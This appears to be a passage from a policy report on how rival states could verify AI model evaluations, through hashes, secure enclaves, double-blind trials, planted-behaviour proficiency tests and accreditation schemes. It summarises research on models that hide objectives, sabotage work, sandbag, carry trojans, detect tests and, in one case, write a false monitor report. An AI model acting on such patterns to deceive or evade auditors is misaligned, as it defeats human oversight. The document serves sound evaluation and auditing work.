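Evaluators can check that they have the same model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common procedure, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different models will not share one by accident, and nobody knows how to make two that do. The hash also reveals nothing useful about the weights. Laboratories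 in two hostile countries could therefore confirm over the phone that they had tested the same 140-gigabyte file, with more certainty than any seal on a vial provides.

But a fingerprint can't show how similar two files are. If a hosting company compresses a model or saves it in another format, the fingerprint changes even if the model behaves the same. The fingerprint also covers only the file, while a score also depends on the questions, settings and harness. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) therefore fingerprint the model, the test software and the questions, and tie all three to the score in a signed record that goes into a public log.

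Identical files don't always give identical answers, either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open models on their own computers and sent the same 100 queries to commercial services hosting those models. Even with randomness switched off, the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' computers, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A second laboratory should expect to reproduce a score within some margin, even if the wording of the answers differs.

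### Finding the right file

Matching fingerprints show that two evaluators tested the same model, but not that the developer uses it. Inspectors at a chemical plant choose their own samples, but an AI evaluator usually gets whatever the developer supplies, and a developer that wants to stay below a treaty threshold could supply a weaker model than the one it uses. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case with the opposite motive, in which a leading AI company tested 27 private variants of its models on a public ranking and then published the best result.

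A product name is not enough to identify a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for instance, has a June 2025 version and a September 2025 version, which Epoch AI lists separately as *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* and *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)*.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest comparing a model's fingerprints after training, during the evaluation and in use. Inspectors could check the fingerprint taken after training by re-running part of the training and seeing whether it produced the same weights. Scher and Thiergart thought this technique was one to four years away. They argue that such a scheme can work even if the developer is dishonest, provided it takes part. The check on the model in use may be the most intrusive, because it requires trustworthy equipment on the machines that serve the developer's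 customers.

Without such equipment, evaluators can only judge from the model's answers. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting that a hosting company had swapped a model for a compressed version. Software trained to tell the two apart was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Test scores hardly helped, since the compressed version of one large model scored 77.8 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 78.2 for the original. A statistical comparison of answers worked for some models but failed when the compressed version handled only a fifth of the requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that handles partial swaps better but is designed for models whose weights are public.

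Swaps may be easier to detect under a treaty than these results suggest. A developer evading a threshold would have to supply a noticeably weaker model, and larger differences between models are easier to detect. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, similar software could tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time, and could tell larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator could also repeat its tests through the public interface after release, though the developer might recognise the questions and send them to the weaker model.

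*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another approach, based on cryptography. The developer commits to a record of every intermediate value in a calculation. The verifier then picks a random path back through the model and checks each step against the weights. This gives evidence that an answer came from particular weights, but the method assumes that those weights were the right ones.

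None of this reveals an undeclared model. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research, where no outsider can send it questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest using intelligence services to look for signs of such a model, but acknowledge that two of its most important uses, AI research and hacking, may be hard to detect.

### New versions and safeguards

A chemical sample's test result still holds whatever the factory does later, but findings about AI products go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer could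 replace the version under test even within the two weeks or so that the OPCW gives a laboratory.

Testing every version fully would be expensive, so a network might test a random selection. Suppose it tests one version in four, and a developer's versions go over the threshold and stay there. The network has a 75 per cent chance of missing the first version over the threshold, but only a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of missing all of the first four. If versions change every few weeks, random checks would probably catch a lasting breach within a few months, but that may be too late for a dangerous model.

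Scher and Thiergart also suggest a secure record of changes, which could show that a released model differs only slightly from the one evaluators tested. They note that developers often modify models between outside testing and release. The idea's weakness is that a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, a short round of extra training can remove many of a model's refusals.

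Safeguards are a further complication because the fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover all of them. A model may refuse a request because of its training, but a separate filter, which the fingerprint misses, may also block the request before the model answers. A test with the filter on shows what an ordinary customer can get, and a test with it off shows what the developer's staff, its government or a thief could get. If a threshold exists because rivals fear a model's hacking ability, the test with the filter off seems more relevant. An agreement would have to treat the two configurations as separate test items and require the developer to provide both.

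### A copy kept for later

A stored model would be more useful than the vials the OPCW keeps in reserve, because evaluators could test it as often as they liked. When elicitation improved, they could test it again and find abilities that everybody had missed. If an evaluator were suspected of hiding results, others could repeat its work on the same model. An old model with well-established scores could also serve as a control sample.

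The obstacle is that the weights are among the developer's most valuable property. Unlike someone who steals one vial of nerve agent, someone who steals the weights has the whole model and can make more copies, and nobody can get them all back. Every extra site that stores the weights adds to the risk of theft.

One solution is for the developer to keep the model file and the network to keep only its fingerprint. In a dispute, the developer would have to produce a file that matched the fingerprint, so it could not substitute another model. It could still destroy the file and claim to have lost it. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory destroyed samples that might have incriminated it. The agreement would therefore have to treat a missing file as a serious violation in itself.

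Alternatively, the network could store an encrypted copy and divide the key among several states, so that opening it required, say, four of six. A developer's home state could block an embarrassing re-test if it had a veto, but if it had none, rival states might open the file together and take the model. A data centre that all sides trusted would avoid this choice, but rivals would need a large diplomatic effort to set one up.

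### Where the testing happens

Evaluators can reach a model in four main ways.

| Place of testing | What the evaluator can check | What somebody has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's interface | How the service behaves that day | That the right model answers, and that the developer doesn't study the questions |
| Developer's premises | Fingerprint and settings, if inspectors can examine the machines | That the equipment is genuine and neither side takes the other's secrets |
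| Evaluator's own computers | The file itself and every setting | That nobody steals the weights |
| Secure computing environment | Fingerprints of the software and, if the design includes them, of the model and questions | The makers of the hardware, and any code that nobody inspected |

Even an evaluator who runs the model on its own computers needs a fingerprint from the developer's working systems to show that the model being tested is the one in use.

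Outside auditors mostly have the first kind of access. They typically see only a fixed user interface, without control over sampling or internal records, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). This access also exposes their questions to the developer. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but they may still leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Under a treaty, a developer could use leaked questions to train a model either to pass or to fail.

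Handing over the weights would solve this, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights to protect a test. Evaluators also need to be able to keep the weights secure. UK AISI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had recently changed its evaluation security and that work remained.

Inspectors could run deeper tests on the developer's premises, such as training the model further to see what it can learn. Scher and Thiergart consider on-site testing a workable substitute while secure hardware is immature, though it puts both sides' secrets at greater risk.

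### How a secure environment works

A secure environment, or enclave, is meant to let two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets. It depends on chips that encrypt everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature.

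In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party rents the computer and both check its signed fingerprint. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. The enclave then releases the result to whoever both sides agreed should receive it. Trask and colleagues call this double-blind because neither side sees the other's material. Everyone knows that a test is taking place, however, so it isn't double-blind in the sense used for laboratory tests.

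*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial in 2024 that used stand-ins. The British institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes with everybody on the same call. Transfer and computation took only 71 seconds, and the rest was spent preparing the test and getting approvals.

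In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype to run standard tests on a small Llama model. They used ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected AI chip. They also had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on the AI chip. The prototype can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original. But if the test had set a threshold of 55 per cent, the two models would have fallen on opposite sides of it, and the proof would have attached the wrong verdict to the original.

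Newer chips have largely removed the slowdown that enclaves cause for small models. Cai and colleagues tested an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip and measured a loss of speed of about 3 per cent when the model handled 64 requests at once, and 15 per cent when it handled one.

### The 2026 trial

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Until then, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator had to expose its questions or the developer had to expose its weights. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about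 content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

This is good evidence that two cooperative organisations can run such a test. Trask and colleagues' technical report gives neither scores nor the dated version of the model, so it shows little about how Gemini performed.

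The trial also required more trust than its name suggests. Hidden parts of the developer's code were supposed to call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit that rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would run without inspection. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore developed the model, owned the computers and ran part of the system for checking them. A rival government would have much less reason to trust Google than AVERI did.

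An enclave's protection depends on the computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer not colluding. The processors and AI chips in these trials came from American companies, so China, for example, would have to trust firms under American jurisdiction. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. This makes results harder to fake, but it also gives an attacker more chances to steal secrets. If each of three systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are, in which case a false result could go unnoticed. There is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one is compromised, which is enough to leak the weights.

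Size is another limitation. The trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests this will be necessary, because a trusted report from one chip may give auditors too little information about a model that runs on many.

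The need for joint approval may be harder to fix. Good elicitation takes many rounds of adjustment, and 100 rounds at the 2024 trial's pace would take about 45 hours of meetings. A developer that wanted a low score could also reject any code that looked likely to raise it. The party that rents the computer can also switch it off. A treaty would need to limit the grounds for refusal and have a neutral party run the computer.

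### The developer's permission

Developers currently decide who may test their models and how, according to Adan and colleagues, and evaluators who probe too hard risk losing access. Britain's experience with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models shows how quickly access can change. When Anthropic judged the first one too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess its safety, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, the institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability. In September 2026, however, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

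If a friendly government's evaluator can lose access to a model between two versions, a rival government's evaluator would need a legal right to access, and access alone would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and at the highest level auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. A treaty between rivals would need something close to that level, but Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible in January 2026.

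### A sample that can recognise the test

An AI model may recognise signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently from how it would in ordinary use. Chemical and nuclear analysis have no similar problem, because a sample such as a nerve agent does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory.

UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in one of its closed test environments and told it to learn what it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a lot about a test environment from inside it. Because the agent was told to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often models notice a test unprompted, or how often they then change their behaviour.

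The other safeguards in this section don't help much if a model can tell when it is being tested. A fingerprint proves that the tested weights are the ones in use, but the same weights can behave differently in tests and in use. Sending the model to more laboratories may not help, because it may recognise all their tests. This problem is probably worst for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would disable its safeguards. It can also affect capability scores if a model deliberately does badly. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that evaluators have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

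A network could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in records of ordinary use. But those records would belong to the developer and contain its customers' private data, so they might be as hard to get as the weights.

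## Whether evaluators can be tested with planted behaviours

A network would need some models whose correct result it already knew, even if evaluators could copy and seal models perfectly. Organisers of the OPCW's proficiency tests add known chemicals to clean soil or water. AI researchers do something similar in "auditing games", where they train a behaviour into a model and then ask people or software to find it without telling them what it is.

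### How researchers plant a behaviour

Evaluators long had only a handful of altered models to practise on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, covering 14 behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another invents citations about AI safety. A third gives only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

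All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that it would behave normally the rest of the time. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that has the behaviour. Llama then acted as the documents described when told it was that model.

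Many of the altered models then admitted the behaviour when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A harsher version also marked the original confessions as wrong. The researchers used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the models not to admit it, which produced four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

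A spiked sample is only useful if the organiser has checked that it contains the substance. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 situations meant to bring out its planted behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did. But a model can meet that standard and still show the behaviour only faintly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a companion set of AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance how clearly a model had to show its stated behaviour, and only seven of 13 models passed. An evaluator that found nothing in one of the other six might have been right, and marking it down would then have been unfair.

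### Four teams and one hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Companies often train models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the reward model's biases and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the hidden objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model through an interface.

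Access probably made the difference, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also have been due to skill or luck. The result is still a problem for a treaty, because outside evaluators usually have the same restricted access. A proficiency test should give evaluators the access they would have in a real case. Otherwise a good score is weak evidence of how well they would do in one.

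Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't replay this game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, since an agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt. One agent found the hidden goal of the Marks model in 13 per cent of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent. The most important tools were those for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, which is consistent with the fourth team's failure.

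Anthropic tried two other agents on models with planted behaviours. One held hundreds of probing conversations, which revealed seven of ten behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. The other was told which behaviour to look for and wrote a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Testing for a known behaviour is evidently easier than finding an unknown one, and a network would have to decide which skill to test.

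Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned, and tried it on a replica of the Marks model. With the add-on, the replica described 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it. It never stated the goal behind them, which was to please the reward model. Whether an evaluator with that result should pass depends on what the organiser wanted it to find.

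### What makes a planted behaviour hard to find

Sheshadri and colleagues also built an automated auditor and ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. The auditor made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0 per cent, used a helper model to write varied scraps of text for the altered model to continue. The continuations sometimes revealed things the model would not say in conversation. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models began reporting faults they didn't have and the auditor spent time investigating them.

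The method of planting mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained with documents and given the milder training to keep quiet about the behaviour, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained with conversations and given the harsher version. Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17.

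An organiser therefore has a lot of control over how good an evaluator looks. Chemical tests have a similar problem, as with the ethanimidamides, but chemists can at least state how much of a substance they added. Hidden behaviours have no equivalent of parts per million. The closest substitute would be to have a few reference auditors test each model first, and to publish how often they succeeded.

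Newer methods have raised the scores only a little. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on achieved a 59 per cent success rate on AuditBench, against 53 per cent for the next-best method in their comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their own best tool, so the real lead may be about one percentage point. The add-on also has to be trained on hundreds of altered versions of the same model, which an outside evaluator could hardly make if the company keeps the model's weights secret. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. A score would then apply to the auditor and its material together, and an evaluator that changed either would need to be tested again.

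### Clean models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and an auditor loses no marks if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An evaluator that reported the same ten common faults in every model could therefore get a respectable score. Laboratory networks guard against this with blanks, which are samples that don't contain the substance being tested for. A test of AI evaluators would need models with no planted behaviour for the same reason.

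In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who did not know which model was which then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

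The sample is small, and random guessing would get all five models right one time in 32, but the researcher's confidence and the transcripts he found make luck unlikely. The test was easy, however, because the saboteur models had not learned to hide their sabotage or to behave well when they noticed signs of a test. The researcher also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so the experiment tested a company's own procedure rather than an independent evaluator.

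The agent on its own clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected plain evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. A proficiency test that marked only the final verdict would have recorded two misses without showing that the summary was at fault. A faulty summary is probably much easier to fix than a failure to find the evidence.

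The clean models also caused trouble. One of them, while acting as a monitor, wrote a plainly false and misleading report, and the researcher counted this against it. A chemist can analyse a blank to confirm that it contains none of the relevant substances, but a "clean" model is only one in which nobody has planted anything, and it may have faults of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might likewise report Llama's existing quirks. It would be absurd to fail an evaluator for a false alarm when it had found a real fault that the organiser didn't know about.

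One solution is to ask evaluators only about specified behaviours and give each altered model an unaltered twin. Kane and colleagues made five such pairs. In one pair, the altered model fails to warn users of obvious dangers if its instructions say that nobody will review its answers, while its twin always warns them. They tried ten known methods of getting a model to reveal hidden faults and collected 100 answers from each model with each method. The faults appeared about equally often in both models in a pair, so an evaluator relying on these methods could only have guessed which one had been altered.

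Kane and colleagues then trained a small part of each model on examples of the suspected fault. The altered models learned the fault faster than their twins in all five pairs. But to use this method, the evaluator needs permission to train the model and has to suspect roughly the right fault beforehand.

### The closest thing to a recurring test

An American intelligence research agency, IARPA, has run something much more like a laboratory network's proficiency tests. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and concerned trojans, which are hidden responses trained into a model and set off by a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on an image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

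The tests came in rounds. Research teams received some models to practise on and submitted detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST ran the software on separate test models, using machines cut off from the internet. The teams never had access to the test models, so they could not study them. The scores went on a public leaderboard.

Several of the programme's problems would also affect a test of evaluators. Teams could submit software about every 12 hours, so they could improve their scores on the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to check for this. The original scoring rule penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams reported less extreme probabilities. The programme eventually replaced it with a rule that measured only how well the software separated altered models from clean ones.

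False alarms were a problem throughout. Detectors flagged models that were merely inaccurate, so the test team had to make its clean models very accurate. Ordinary training also produced shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit in much the same way as planted trojans. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

Scores also depended on how strong the trojans were. For an April 2024 round with language models, NIST accepted only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and four teams' software perfectly separated the altered models from the clean ones. On models with less reliable trojans, which NIST had left out of the round, results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker trojans had made little difference. An organiser that tested evaluators only on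 strong planted behaviours could therefore give them full marks without learning how they would handle weaker ones.

TrojAI graded research teams' software, not organisations that evaluate models and report to governments. Nobody seems to have run a recurring, scored test of such organisations with planted behaviours. TrojAI's models were also small by current standards, with at most nine billion weights. Even so, as the models grew, the number per round fell from 1,200 in the first image round to 24 in the April 2024 round.

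### Items that leak or wear out

A laboratory uses up a spiked sample, and the next test can contain a different chemical. An altered model can be reused, but it becomes useless for grading once participants learn which behaviour was planted in it. The AuditBench models and their training data are public, so the models are good for practice but poorly suited to grading. An organiser would need new models for each test unless it kept the old ones secret.

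The method of planting a behaviour can also make it easier to detect. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that extra training makes concentrated changes to a model's weights, so an auditor who can compare the altered model with the original may be able to isolate the planted behaviour. Reese and colleagues found trojans much easier to detect when the test team had added them to an existing model than when it had trained the model from scratch. An evaluator could therefore become good at recognising recently altered models, which would not help with a real model whose fault had been there from the start.

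Giving the clean models harmless extra training would remove part of this clue. The organiser could also plant harmless odd behaviours alongside the fault, as Shenoy and colleagues did in some of their models, so that evaluators couldn't assume the first odd behaviour they found was the fault.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Training a behaviour into a model can leave clues that help an auditor find it. One AuditBench model praises Anthropic's researchers, and the automated auditor rarely discovered this favouritism through conversation alone. When the auditor made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that had picked up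 the same favouritism gradually, from a large mixture of ordinary text, might not have produced such users.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that narrow training of this kind may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. If so, a good score would overstate how well an evaluator does on real models. A score could also understate it, since the harsher training against disclosure may make some planted behaviours harder to find than natural ones that no one has tried to conceal.

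Kane and colleagues tried their method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if distressed after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. When they trained 5 per cent of a small add-on to Qwen, the model fabricated results at 64 per cent of the level it reached after they trained the whole add-on. The same comparison gave zero for two other faults, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, and a large search by other researchers had found no prompts that produced either. At least one method therefore works on natural behaviours as well as planted ones, but two examples are very few, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

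A network could use such natural behaviours as test items. The IAEA did something similar when it sent laboratories both soil from near Chernobyl and water that it had spiked with radioactive substances. If evaluators that did well on planted behaviours also did well on natural ones, the planted items would be easier to trust. But with natural behaviours the organiser can't be sure of the full answer, because failing to find a fault doesn't prove that it is absent.

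### Testing whether evaluators draw out full ability

Planted behaviours test whether an evaluator notices something a model does. When evaluators measure a model against a capability threshold, the more likely mistake is to report too low a score because they elicited the model's ability poorly. To detect this, the organiser needs a reference model whose full ability it knows and the evaluators don't. If the model can solve 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and an evaluator reports 45 per cent, the evaluator failed to elicit 25 percentage points of the model's ability.

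An organiser could make a reference model by locking part of a model's ability. Shenoy and colleagues trained 28 models of roughly this kind for another purpose, including one that answers mathematics questions correctly only when it receives a password. The organiser could measure the ability exactly by using the password, then give the model to evaluators without it. However, evaluators normally miss abilities because they use poor prompts, too few tools or too small a budget, and a password lock does not test whether they avoid these mistakes. Deliberate concealment is a different and harder problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that auditors could not reliably identify models that hide their abilities.

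The organiser could instead test an ordinary model far more thoroughly than any participant has the resources to, and use the result as the reference value. For example, if the American score on SQuAD 2.0 in the 2024 pilot had been the reference value, the basic British method would have fallen 9.4 points short. This kind of item is more realistic, but its reference value is only the best result anyone has achieved so far. A participant that beat it might be the most skilful evaluator in the network, so the organiser should check how the participant got a high result before treating it as an error.

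Too much further training can also make a result misleading, because the evaluator may teach the model an ability it didn't have. Kane and colleagues credit earlier work by Donoway and colleagues with a formal distinction between drawing out an ability and teaching one. When Kane and colleagues trained too large a share of the weights in their own experiments, the models without the hidden behaviour learned it too, and the difference between them and the models that already had it disappeared. A capability test would therefore also need a blank, which is a model known to lack the ability. If an evaluator reported a high score for the blank, the organiser would know that the evaluator's method had created the result.

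### A test with ten models

Suppose an organiser sends each evaluator six altered models and four clean ones. An evaluator passes if it finds at least five of the altered models and raises no false alarm. No study has used this design, and the following figures are illustrative arithmetic that assumes independent errors. If an evaluator detects an altered model with probability d and wrongly accuses a clean one with probability f, its chance of passing is

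[d⁶ + 6 × d⁵ × (1 − d)] × (1 − f)⁴.

| Evaluator | Finds at least five of six | No false alarm | Passes one test | Passes three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects 80%, 5% false alarms | 66% | 81% | 53% | 15% |
| Detects 95%, 1% false alarms | 97% | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin for each model | 11% | 6% | 0.7% | Almost never |

A single test is enough to exclude guessers, but a mediocre evaluator passes it about half the time. Requiring an evaluator to pass three tests in a row distinguishes mediocre evaluators from good ones much better, but a good evaluator would also fail that requirement one time in five. This is an argument for allowing one lapse, as the OPCW does.

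Today's automated auditors would usually fail such a test. One that found 58 per cent of planted behaviours, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, would pass about 20 per cent of the time, even if it never raised a false alarm. An evaluator would presumably do better by running such an auditor many times and having people read the results.

Errors would probably cluster, as in the OPCW's tests, so the six altered models should differ in both the behaviour and how the organiser planted it. The evaluator should also have to name each behaviour and supply records that demonstrate it, which would make lucky guesses much rarer.

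The organiser should also keep secret how many models were altered. If evaluators knew that exactly six were, one with no skill could accuse five models at random and be right about all five in 6 of 252 cases, or 2.4 per cent. That is more than three times the coin-tosser's chance. The organiser can prevent this by changing the mix of altered and unaltered models from one test to the next.

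## Which schemes for approving AI evaluators already exist

By October 2026 Singapore had begun to accredit firms that test AI products, and California and Illinois had passed laws on outside auditors of AI. None of these schemes is known to test evaluators on models for which the organiser already has the correct result. The schemes mainly serve customers and domestic regulators, so approval under one gives a rival government little reason to accept an evaluator's findings.

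The American laws mostly concern auditors, who check whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires, and who may never test a model themselves. An agreement with a capability threshold would need evaluators, who test models.

### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is the closest of these schemes to laboratory accreditation. A minister announced it on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, runs the programme and has since accredited a first batch of firms.

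AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five headings under which the foundation assesses firms. Only one concerns the tests themselves, and under it the foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The other four concern the firm's track record, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. A firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore.

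Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a documented set of risks. The foundation warns customers that it doesn't extend to newly emerging risks or to changes made after a test. These limits are sensible and similar to those of a laboratory accredited for particular methods. But the accredited firms test products such as a hospital's or bank's chatbot, and a firm that does this well may have little experience measuring how good a leading model is at hacking.

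The foundation's programme description, published before the launch, lists no check on whether a firm is independent of its customers. It also mentions no test with known answers, no comparison between firms, and no procedure for withdrawing accreditation before the 12 months are up. A weak firm could still lose its accreditation at renewal, but the first renewals are not due until 2027.

The foundation, which charges no fees, also has a reason to accredit firms generously. It introduces accredited firms to possible customers and wants to build up a supply of testers, and a long list of firms makes both easier. The OPCW has a similar interest in having laboratories from many countries, but it publishes their grades, so outsiders can see if it lowers its standards.

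Singapore could compare its testing firms fairly cheaply. The accreditation programme grew out of a "sandbox" that pairs companies using AI with outside testers. The sandbox has covered 30 applications in 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The foundation could have two or three firms test the same application without seeing each other's results, then check how far the results differ. It could also plant a few faults in a copy of the application and see which firms find them.

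### California designates some auditors and registers the rest

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for a broader group.

Under SB 813, a state body called the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An applicant must submit its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the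 control of the companies it assesses.

An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct form of pressure, but the organisation may still be influenced by the hope of being hired again the next year.

In deciding how an organisation can lose its designation, the agency must consider

- failure to follow appropriate standards,
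- false statements in applications, reports or disclosures,
- conflicts of interest,
- poor documentation,
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence, and
- lapses in cybersecurity.

This is broader than the OPCW's list in some respects, but it contains nothing like a false positive in a proficiency test. The agency could probably add such a test, since the law lets it set the detailed criteria. Designated organisations must also report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report how often they have been wrong, which would be hard to know without such a test.

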